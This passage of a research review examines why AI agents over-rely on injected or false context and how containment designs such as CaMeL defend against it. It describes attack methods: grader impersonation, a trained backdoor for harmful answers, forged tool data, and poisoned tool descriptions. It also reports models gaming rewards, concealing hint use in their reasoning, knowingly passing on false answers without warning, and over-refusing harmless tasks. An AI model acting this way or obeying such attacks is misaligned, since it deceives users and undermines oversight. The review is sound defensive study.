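These numbers probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with such a statement alone. The researchers also used the system and developer messages, which have more authority, to instruct the models to think carefully about each party's preferences. Without that instruction, the models often ignored the statement and did the task.

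GPT-5.5, the only model in the table with safety training, was much less responsive than the o3 checkpoints. It followed the grader more clearly when the statement came in the developer's message, which fits the instruction hierarchy, although the researchers did not test that explanation. The two gaps fell from 40 and 19 points to slightly below zero when a one-line label added to the user's message suggested that the task concerned a subtle bug. In some transcripts, GPT-5.5 treated the stated preference as a possible trap and chose the other style.

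The prompt-based results also don't show the rise seen during o3's training. When the statement was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one on two, and they tied on the fifth. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint's more frequent metagaming obscured the trend, but they acknowledge that these results do little to distinguish that explanation from no increase at all. Attackers depend on how a model responds to text in its context, and there is no consistent evidence that more reinforcement learning made o3 easier to fool with such text.

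Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, began harmful requests with a paragraph in which the user claims to be John, one of the people grading the model during its training. John says he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to 313 requests, with or without this paragraph.

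The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for harmful answers only when the paragraph was present. After 150 steps, the model gave harmful answers to 96% of the requests with the paragraph and to fewer than 1% without it. The effect also occurred with similar claims, including a paraphrase without the original's key words, but was weaker when the user denied being a grader. In 94% of the harmful cases, the model's reasoning included the grader's wish for full answers as a reason to comply. In 22%, the reasoning mentioned that the conversation might be a test, but the model still answered.

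Reinforcement learning can make a model defer strongly to anyone who claims to be the grader, though Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model this way. Before the training, impersonating the grader failed completely. But they rewarded the model for exactly this deference, and ordinary training would do so only if claims to be the grader appeared in it and predicted the reward.

Models are more easily swayed when a prompt states how their work will be scored and no safety rule conflicts with scoring well. In the School of Reward Hacks task collection, a prompt might ask for a thank-you note and mention that the score depends on the number of phrases like "grateful". Khursheed and colleagues report that gpt-oss-20b often games these tasks even without extra training. The user did supply the scoring rule, though, so a model that pads the note with thanks may be trying to give the user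 what they measure.

None of these studies tested false claims about grading placed in web pages or ordinary tool results, the channels attackers can most easily reach. They show that reward hints can sway some models, especially before safety training, but they don't yet show a practical attack on a released model.

### Answer hints

Researchers have spent longer studying a related kind of hint that points to an answer instead of a rewarded style. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Some were social, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others resembled leaks from the grading process, such as metadata with an answer field or code that checks for a particular letter. Models often switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their chain of thought.

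Researchers first used these tests to find out whether a model's chain of thought reveals the real reasons for its answer, but the tests also measure over-reliance when the hint is wrong. Anthropic reported that its newer models used such hints far less, in some settings almost never. Later tests on 30 models, including ten Claude models, found that all of them still followed wrong hints some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a wrong answer suggested by a user, but it followed leaked grading code far more than any other wrong hint.

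We would expect that difference if reinforcement learning teaches models to give special weight to signs of the grade. But grading code is also better evidence of the right answer than a user's guess, so a model that used both only as evidence might show the same difference.

A study of one model at successive stages of training fits the third view less well. Arav Dhoot tested four public versions of OLMo-3, an open model, on 100 questions that it could usually answer. He put a wrong answer, as a hint, in a block of metadata before each question and ran each version 20 times per question. The version with only basic training on text followed the hint about one time in ten. The rate nearly doubled after supervised fine-tuning, then fell slightly after training on preferred and rejected answers. It was lowest in the final version, after reinforcement learning. A smaller test on harder questions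 showed a similar rise and fall.

Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model more responsive to apparent leaks from the grader. The drop at the last stage was marginal, though, and the two experiments rewarded different behavior. OLMo-3's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that could be checked, so a model gained nothing by copying a wrong one. It had little reason to learn to trust metadata unless the training tasks contained accurate hints. In the o3 experiment, the researchers made the user's wishes conflict with the grader's, and the model had to follow the grader to score well. The third view is more plausible for training in which signs of the grade are visible and accurate than for reinforcement learning in general.

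Dhoot also found that the later training stages changed how the model explained its answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model hid the hint's influence in 43% of the cases where it followed the hint. It often worked out the right answer, pointed out the mismatch, and then gave the hinted answer anyway. After preference training, it hid the influence in more than half of such cases, sometimes by changing a step of the calculation without saying so to reach the hinted answer. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably change this.

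### Do models seek reward at all?

Critics question whether any of this amounts to seeking reward, largely because of how models behave in everyday use. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, recorded more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Yet people use that model every day to discuss software design and write code, and some heavy users report almost never seeing it cheat. If it sought reward everywhere, it should waste a lot of effort searching for hidden tests and answer keys that do not exist.

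These critics suggest that training often instills habits instead of a goal. A model might learn to present its work as more complete than it is because doing so earned high grades in training. It may continue after the user objects, even though it appears to understand the objection. A model that wanted approval would change its approach at that point, so its persistence suggests a habit that has outlasted its usefulness.

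Supporters reply that contrastive fine-tuning was designed to detect this kind of flexibility. The two copies of a model start identical and face the same tasks, so a fixed habit would produce the same style in both. But the models changed their style, and in the late checkpoint even their honesty, to match what they believed the grader wanted. Supporters also dispute the critics' account of everyday use, because other programmers regularly see models cheat on ordinary coding work.

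The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Critics can accept that models adapt to a grader when a task looks graded, and still doubt that they do so in open-ended conversation. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and most of their tasks were short programming exercises like those that models are rewarded for solving in training. It is still unclear how far the behaviour extends beyond such tasks.

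Critics of the idea of metagaming argue that any capable model will work out where a prompt probably came from, and that it can't know which of those inferences the prompt's author considers off limits. They also argue that if a prompt mentions rewards, it is sensible for the model to think about rewards. OpenAI agrees that metagaming does no harm in itself, but worries that a model might behave well only because it expects oversight, and then behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

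People who accept that the o3 checkpoint sought reward still disagree about why. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argued that the checkpoint must have wanted reward on the current task, because a model with hidden long-term aims would not expose itself for so little gain. The reply was that this checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear well behaved, so it had no reason to think exposure would harm it. A model that wanted reward on the task would behave differently from one with long-term aims once nobody was grading it, but either would have a reason to act on convincing forged evidence of what the grader wanted.

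## Fourth view: security should not depend on the model's judgement

Many security researchers think over-reliance needs a remedy outside the model. Whatever causes over-reliance, they expect attackers to keep finding text that fools models, so they want the surrounding software to limit what a fooled model can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends restricting the model the way an operating system restricts programs, which can open only the files the system allows.

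### Why training the reader may never be enough

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name on a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own commands separately from the data, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Marking some text as data, or training the model to ignore instructions in it, makes attacks harder but may never stop them completely.

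David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools allow, and to restrict those tools with fixed safeguards that do not use a language model. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from strangers should then have only the tools its owner would let a stranger use.

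A low attack success rate gives limited protection, because attackers can try again. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 300 emails then has a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Zverev and colleagues and Russinovich tested changes inside the model that reduced attacks substantially, but a determined attacker may need only one success.

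### Paying an invoice

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It develops Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and proposes an extension.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that Hartley Plumbing emailed this week. The planning model sees this request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program:

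```
invoice = find_email("Hartley Plumbing invoice")
amount  = read_with_ai(invoice, "total amount due")
account = saved_payee("Hartley Plumbing")
send_money(account, amount)
```

An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, then runs the program:

1. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
2. It gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and can only return the amount due.
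3. It attaches a record to every value, listing where the value came from and who may read it. The amount came from an outside email, while the account number came from the user's saved payees. Anything the program calculates from the amount inherits the amount's record.
4. Before it sends any money, it runs a fixed policy that checks the action, the values and their records, and allows or denies the payment.

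Suppose the policy requires the account number to come from the user or the saved payees, and accepts an amount from an email only if it is £500 or less. The real bill is £180. The table shows what happens if an attacker alters the email.

| Change to the email | Result |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger | Nothing happens. The planning model never sees it, the reading model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards email. |
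| A new account number | The money still goes to the saved account. If the program had taken the number from the email, the policy would have denied the payment. |
| A total of £4,800 | The policy denies the payment. |
| A total of £480 | The user overpays by £300. |

The design stops the first attack by protecting the control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. The policy protects the data flow, meaning the values the agent uses in those actions. The record of permitted readers helps protect privacy. For example, a policy could stop a program from emailing the user's bank statement to the plumber, who is not a permitted reader.

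A stricter policy would prevent the £300 loss. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one that forbids taking either the recipient or the amount from an untrusted source, but it would also block the genuine invoice, since the amount appears only in the email. Payments to new suppliers are harder to handle because the account number appears only on the invoice. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task, in which the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file that contains both the payee and the amount. Someone has to decide in advance which of these payments to allow.

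CaMeL checks its policies only as the program runs, so it may detect a forbidden payment only after many other steps have run. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension also examines every possible path through the program before the program starts. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to write a better program.

### Security and lost usefulness

CaMeL protects a single agent, but developers increasingly build systems in which agents pass work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an attack can succeed even when every agent uses CaMeL. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

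Neither the database agent's planning model nor the coordinator's received the instruction. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends the request separately from any untrusted values, and its interpreter rejects requests that contain tool output.

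They then tested five models on 97 harmless tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. They set no policies, so these results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading. The table shows how often each model completed the harmless tasks, along with its attack success rate without CaMeL.

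| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

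Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. In a second test, on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 87.5% to 79.5%.

For the two strongest models, the measured benefit is small. Protecting GPT-5.5 reduced its usefulness by 20.6 percentage points, although none of the benchmark's attacks had succeeded against it without protection. The case for protecting it depends on attacks that the benchmark does not contain, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that its score of zero does not show it could resist attackers who adapt. Ma and colleagues used adaptive attacks when they compared ten defences in June 2026. They found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of their five models.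 *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks comparably to an unprotected agent, but these newer results do not support that claim.

Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can take another step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps in its program. A request to do everything on an online to-do list is especially difficult because the list determines the actions. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that filter or mark the text.

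Some failures in the industrial test were a form of over-reliance. When a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The main agent had written its program before the reply arrived, and the program used the data without checking it.

### When the attacker forges data instead of commands

Separating the two models stops a planted instruction from adding actions, but the reading model can still return a false value. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* by making untrusted text look like part of a tool's own records. For example, an email tool might return each message with separate fields for the sender and the body. An attacker writes a body that appears to end the message and start a second one from the user's colleague. A language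 model may read this as two messages, although a conventional program would treat it all as the body of one email.

The researchers also demonstrated the attack on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They proposed a malicious change to a software project and included in its description a forged tool result that showed a harmless change. The agents mistook the forged result for the code they had been asked to review and tried to merge the malicious change. Each agent asked the user for permission first, but described the harmless version. Human approval adds little protection if the person relies on the agent's account.

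Ordinary planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5.2, while forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The table shows how CaMeL changed the success rate of forged data.

| Protection | Forged data succeeds | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| CaMeL, separation only | 25.0% | not compared here |
| CaMeL, strict tracking and policies | 0.0% | 36.5% |

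CaMeL's normal tracking did little better than separation alone, at 23.1%. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug in which the software lost the record of a value's origin when the reading model extracted that value from a tool result. Conventional software can fail too, but a programmer can find and fix this kind of error. Strict tracking also follows indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that decides which of two trusted values the program uses. It stopped every forgery in the test, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks.

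A simpler defence adds a random code to the name of each genuine field, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2". The attacker cannot predict the code, and the prompt tells the model to trust only fields that carry it. This reduced the success rate of forged-data attacks to 28.7%, while the agent still completed 83.3% of harmless tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement. When the user asked for the total, the model included the false payment even though its code was wrong. The defence therefore still depends on how reliably the model checks the code.

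### Labels that only the model reads

Role tags have the same weakness, because a tool tag only protects against an attack if the model acts on it. In CaMeL, by contrast, software checks the record of a value's origin and refuses the action regardless of the model's judgement. Gros and Gleave tested whether developers could still use the tool tag for protection. They expected untrusted text to do less harm inside the tag, since the instruction hierarchy gives tool returns no authority.

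They tested models acting as graders. They placed the response to be graded in a mock tool call, writing the prompt as though the model had called a tool and received the response as its result. They compared this with putting everything in a user message, and with moving the grading instructions to a system message. They also tried versions with a warning that the response might be manipulative. Seven models marked mathematics answers, scored responses from 1 to 10, and chose the better of two responses.

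The mock tool call gave no broad benefit. In 60 comparisons between layouts with and without it, attacks succeeded more often with it in 29 and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The differences were clearest on the mathematics task, and the table shows the average attack success rates for that task.

| Model | User message only | System and user messages | Mock tool call | System and user messages, with warning | Mock tool call, with warning |
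|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

A warning almost eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 when the response was in a user message, but did not help when the response was in a mock tool call. Gros and Gleave suggest that models trust claims such as "match confirmed" more in a tool result because tool results were usually correct in training. Their explanation fits the first view, but they did not test it. The result may also depend on how much the model reasons. When they replayed the attacks on GPT-5.4 mini with more reasoning, the mock tool call no longer made attacks more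 likely to succeed, but they still succeeded 27% of the time.

Results on the other tasks were less consistent. When the task was to choose between two responses, attacks succeeded at most 13% of the time against six of the models, whatever the layout. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where the mock tool call raised the success rate from 10% to 53%.

CaMeL would not solve the graders' problem either. A grader needs no tools, so CaMeL has no action to block. The attacker wants a false verdict, and the verdict comes from the model that reads the untrusted response.

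### False answers and valid signatures

Containment therefore protects actions better than beliefs. If a user asks when a contract expires and someone has changed the date in the document, the assistant will report the wrong date without breaking any rule about payments or email. Most of the false search answers that Yang and colleagues measured would get past such rules in the same way. Software could withhold every answer that came from an untrusted source, but a search assistant could then answer almost nothing. The software could instead show where the date came from and let the user judge it.

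A false belief can also affect actions that the program already allows. Suppose the invoice program pays at once if the bill is overdue and otherwise waits. An attacker who changes the due date can then decide which it does. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The team, which includes two of CaMeL's designers, considers isolation the strongest available defence against planted instructions but acknowledges that it does not stop this attack.

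Researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model cannot see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possibilities. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in the simpler tasks CaMeL was built for. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unprotected frontier models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent opened the attacker's website when it tried to close the notice. A policy on clicks would help little, because the same click can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is under it.

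Authenticating inputs solves part of the problem. A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a message using a secret key. Software can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. If tools signed their results, the software around the model could reject a forged result before the model read it, and could apply policies based on a result's verified origin.

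However, a signature proves who sent a message, not that the message is true. A signed invoice could still charge for work that Hartley Plumbing never did, and a thief with Hartley's key could sign a fake invoice. A search tool could also validly sign a result that includes a page with a false claim. Hardware checks have a similar limit. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that they cannot directly establish whether the text guiding an agent still means what the user intended.

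### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Together these helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets, according to *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026).

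Containing the AI tool would not have stopped the fake interview, which deceived a person, or the tampered developer tool, which could do harm without a language model. A signature check might have caught the tampered tool if the hackers altered it after its publisher signed it, but not if they altered it before.

Whether containment could have stopped the hackers from using the AI tool depends on how they controlled it. If they planted instructions in text that it read, a design like CaMeL could have kept those instructions from adding any actions. If they gave it orders through an employee's account, CaMeL would have treated the orders as the user's trusted request, and only a limit that applied to every user would have helped, such as denying the tool any access to the wallet engineers' devices. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers,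 according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Withdrawing credentials shuts out hackers who were using them, but it does not stop an AI tool with valid access from acting on planted text.

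## Do models miss the warning signs, or see them and defer anyway?

Developers can limit a deceived model's actions without knowing what deceived it, but to prevent the deception they need to know where the failure occurs. If the model cannot tell a bad input from a good one, they need to give it better information, such as ASIDE's markers for data. If it can tell them apart but uses the bad input anyway, they need to teach it to respond differently.

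The first two views differ on this point. According to Ye and colleagues, a model represents injected text as coming from the role the text imitates, so the model has no mismatch to detect. On the learned-weighting view, a model may detect that a tool result looks wrong and still follow it, because training rewarded following tool results.

### What a probe score shows

Yang and colleagues looked for internal signs that three models using the code executor noticed when it returned a wrong number. They recorded each model's activations just after its program returned a result and before it wrote anything more, and kept only the runs in which the model went on to give that number as its answer. They then trained a probe to tell right numbers from wrong ones using these activations, and tested it on new problems. Its AUROC was 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B,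 so the probe could separate right numbers from wrong ones almost perfectly, even though the models went on to accept both.

As with the role probes, a high score shows that the activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. The researchers trained the probe on labels for this one task, whereas the model's later layers were trained for other purposes.

The probe may also have detected something other than wrongness, such as the unusual number of decimal places that scaling the printed numbers could leave. The false results included large errors and reversed signs, which are easier to detect than a number that is off by a few per cent.

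### Doubts in the reasoning

The models' behaviour is more direct evidence. Nearly all of the 14 models ran more code when the results were false than when they were true, which suggests that many of them were checking. But the researchers used the same factor throughout each problem, so a model that repeated its calculation got the same wrong number again. It could have exposed the fault by running 1 + 1, since the executor would have got that wrong too.

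Yang and colleagues also had a language model read the final reasoning of six models in runs where those models adopted a plausible error. The table shows how often each of four of the models mentioned a conflict, mentioned the right answer, and warned the user.

| Task and model | Mentioned a conflict | Mentioned the right answer | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
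| Code, Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Code, GPT-5.4 nano | 13.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Code, GPT-5.4 mini | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Search, Qwen3-30B (thinking) | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Search, Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
| Search, GPT-5.4 nano | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Search, GPT-5.4 mini | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

The low figures for the GPT models don't show that they noticed fewer conflicts, because OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out passing doubts. Qwen's developer provides the full reasoning, but Qwen's high figures also call for some caution, because a "conflict" could be a remark about rounding or formatting.

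In about two thirds to three quarters of the code runs in the table, the Qwen models wrote down the correct number and then gave the user the false one. In those runs, the model clearly saw the problem and deferred anyway. However, the table covers only runs in which the model adopted the error, so it doesn't show how often doubt led a model to reject an error. Qwen3-235B, for example, adopted only 19.2% of the small numerical errors.

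In search, the same two models mentioned the right answer much less often, so more of those failures may come from missing the warning signs. A model can check a sum by working it out, but it can often check a fact about the world only against its memory.

Other agents do miss many of the signs. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares faults that come with an error message and faults that silently change a value. The silent ones included a fuel level higher than the tank could hold and a stock symbol that didn't match the company. Agents missed the silent faults in 41% of trials and detected them 32 percentage points less often than faults with an error message. When there was a message, the detection rate was almost the same whether the agent needed to retry, reformulate the call or rebuild its plan, so agents seem to respond to the message itself. In some of the trials where they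 missed a silent fault, they also smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user.

### Few doubts reach the user

A user who sees only the final answer won't know the model had doubts unless the answer includes a warning. When the 14 models adopted false content in search and code runs, only 4.2% of their final answers included one. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, which included a warning in 53.3% of its search answers. For the other 13 models, the overall rate was 1.5%.

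The contrast is sharper within a single model, Qwen3-30B, which mentioned a conflict in 312 of the 355 code runs in the table but warned the user in none of them. The prompt asked for a last line containing only a short answer, which may have discouraged warnings, although the model could write more above it.

Muse warned the user but was no better than average at resisting plausible search errors, so warning the user and resisting the error are separate behaviours. Its warnings did at least give the user a reason to check.

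### The same falsehood from a user

If models can detect a false number, they might treat it differently when it comes from a less trusted source. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same kinds of plausible error either as a tool return, in the user's message, or under a "Context" heading in the prompt. The table shows how often the models adopted the errors in each case.

| Information | Tool return | User's message | "Context" heading |
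|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Only the code output shows a large difference. When the user's number was right, the models answered correctly about 97% of the time, compared with about 86% when they worked alone, so they weren't simply ignoring it. They seem to have used the number when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong, as calibrated reliance requires.

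This suggests that the models could catch these errors but mostly failed to do so when the executor made them. The learned-weighting view explains this well, because a code executor is almost never wrong about arithmetic in training, while users often are. Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions differed in more than presentation. The tool prompt told the models to use the executor, and the executor's output came from a program the model had written. A number in a user's message came without a program, and the model could not run one to check it.

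The channel made little difference for search results and summaries, perhaps because the models couldn't reliably work out the answer themselves. Gemma-4-31B even adopted false search results more often when they came from the user than when they came from its own searches (83.7% versus 66.0%).

### Identical commands in different channels

*Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports a similar comparison for commands. In one case, the user asks the model to email a colleague about a meeting. The attacker's text tells the model to send the email to a different address for "secure routing" and claims that the email system will crash otherwise. This text appears either in the user's message or in the description of a tool that the model can see but doesn't need. The attack succeeds if the model sends the email to the attacker's address.

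They kept the malicious instruction and its excuse identical in both versions. But their first comparison had a flaw: the tool version gave the model tools to call, and the user version did not. A model that has no email tool can only write about sending an email. They therefore added a version with the text in the user's message and the same tools available, and scored it by the same rule. Their main measure is

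channel gap = success rate through the tool − success rate through the user's message, with the same tools available.

A negative gap means the model obeys the text less when it comes through a tool. The control changed some results completely. Qwen3 Next 80B obeyed 41.5% of the commands that came through a tool and 16.0% of those in a user's message without tools, so it seemed to trust tools more than users. When tools were available, it obeyed 83.7% of the commands in the user's message, and the gap became −42.2 points.

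The researchers tested ten open models on 98 cases. Five of the models were "agent-native", meaning that their developers advertise tool use as a main aim of their later training, and the other five were general-purpose. The average gap was −11.6 points for the agent-native models and −35.8 for the general-purpose ones. Both groups discounted commands that came through a tool, but the agent-native models did so by 24.2 points less. This difference remained in a statistical model that accounted for model size.

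The gaps varied widely among the agent-native models. Three of them, two from OpenAI and one from Z.ai, had gaps between −1.7 and +10.5 points. The other two had gaps of −26.5 and −42.2 points, within the range of the general-purpose models. The difference between the groups thus depends on three models from two developers. Syed and Yasaei suggest that each model trusts the channels it was trained to trust, but comparing finished models can't establish that.

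### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Attacks were much more effective in tool descriptions than in tool outputs. Among agent-native models, they succeeded 53.3% of the time in descriptions and 6.7% of the time in outputs. Syed and Yasaei conclude that models treat descriptions as instructions and outputs as data.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the figure for descriptions comes from 50 cases and the figure for outputs comes from a different set of 24. The output cases were less persuasive even when the malicious text appeared in a user's message, inside a quoted email or similar document. The table compares each set with the same cases placed in the user's message, with tools available.

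| Models and cases | In the user's message | Through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-native, description cases | 60.4% | 53.3% |
| Agent-native, output cases | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| General-purpose, description cases | 90.1% | 46.0% |
| General-purpose, output cases | 43.3% | 16.7% |

For agent-native models, moving the text into a tool description removed about an eighth of the successes, and moving it into a tool output removed about three quarters. The difference was much smaller for general-purpose models, where moving the text into a description removed about half of the successes and moving it into an output removed about three fifths.

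Agents probably have good reason to take tool descriptions seriously, since the descriptions tell them how to use the tools. The attack also worked partly because the tool was available. When the researchers presented the poisoned description as plain catalogue text for a tool the model could not call, the attack's success rate for agent-native models fell from 53.3% to 25.5%. Commands in the system message worked better than commands that came through tools, so models don't give descriptions the highest authority.

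The success rates themselves are weak evidence about real deployments. On 379 cases from MCPTox, an existing benchmark with realistic tools, the same ten models obeyed only 1.8% to 20.8% of the poisoned descriptions. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on the two sets of cases (rank correlation 0.62).

### Copying activations between runs

Syed and Yasaei then trained probes on the internal activations of two of the models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B. When trained and tested on the same channel, the probes separated malicious from harmless prompts well, with 87% to 99% accuracy in Llama. But a Llama probe trained on user messages was only 50% to 59% accurate on tool descriptions, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor trained on attacks in user messages could therefore miss the same attacks in a tool description.

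They also used activation patching, which tests what activations do by copying them from one run to another. They ran the model on a malicious prompt and a harmless one of similar length, and saved the activations at the last token of each. They then reran the harmless prompt, replacing the last token's activations at one layer with those from the malicious prompt. If this shifts the model's next token towards its response to the malicious prompt, those activations affect the response. Copying in the other direction tests whether harmless activations can undo the effect.

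In Llama, copying in either direction between the two prompts shifted the output as expected at layers 48 and 64 of 80, but had no clear effect at layer 32. The two prompts led to different first tokens in only 6 of 50 cases, and copying from the malicious prompt changed the token in 5 of those. In GPT-OSS 120B, the effect grew steadily from the first layer to the last.

Syed and Yasaei conclude that the model's output depends on a signal of malicious content that simple probes miss, but their experiment supports a weaker conclusion. A model predicts the next token from the last token's activations in the final layer, so copying that token's activations from one prompt to another late in the network will transfer the prediction, regardless of what the activations represent. They also copied activations between malicious and harmless prompts, not between channels, so the experiment doesn't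 explain why a model obeys a description more readily than an output.

### Descriptions that advertise a tool

A tool description can influence an agent without any malicious command. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a request and two tools that did the same thing. They edited one tool's description and counted how often the model correctly used each tool. They ran every test with the tools in both orders, because GPT-4.1 strongly preferred whichever came first.

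One added sentence combined a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose with an instruction to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used it 7.5 times as often as the other tool, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 7.8 times as often. With GPT-4.1, a claim of this kind produced a ratio of 4.4 on its own, and an instruction produced 3.0. Combining several kinds of edit raised the ratio to more than 11 for both models.

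Other edits worked on only one of the models. Adding that Google had developed the tool raised GPT-4.1's use of it to 1.4 times that of the other tool but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers later extended the comparison to 17 models in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025).

The tools were identical and the model had no other information to go on, so choosing the advertised one was not a mistake in itself. But an attacker can write the same sentence, and an agent that chooses tools by their own advertising may send its requests, and the user's data, to the attacker's tool.

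### Steering against false results

Steering can test whether a model uses the information that a probe can read. Yang and colleagues used 200 problems to compute a direction, the average difference between activations after false code results and after true ones. They then added this direction to the activations while the model worked on 100 other problems with plausible errors. If the direction represents something like "this result looks wrong", and the model uses it, adding more of it should make the model less likely to accept the errors.

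Qwen3-30B responded roughly as expected. A small push lowered its adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%, without harming its accuracy when the results were true. A small push in the opposite direction raised adoption to 86%. But a push four times as strong mainly impaired the model's ability to solve problems. Adoption fell to 3%, but accuracy also fell to 2%, and the model solved only 10% of the problems even when the results were true.

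The other two models responded less well. In GPT-OSS-20B, the small push changed adoption and accuracy by only a few problems in 100. In Gemma-4-31B, it lowered adoption from 28% to 25% but cut accuracy from 17% to 7%. The probe had separated true from false results perfectly in Gemma, but that didn't mean pushing along a similar direction would improve its judgement. The comparison is not exact, though, because the researchers estimated the steering direction separately from the probe and applied it at different layers.

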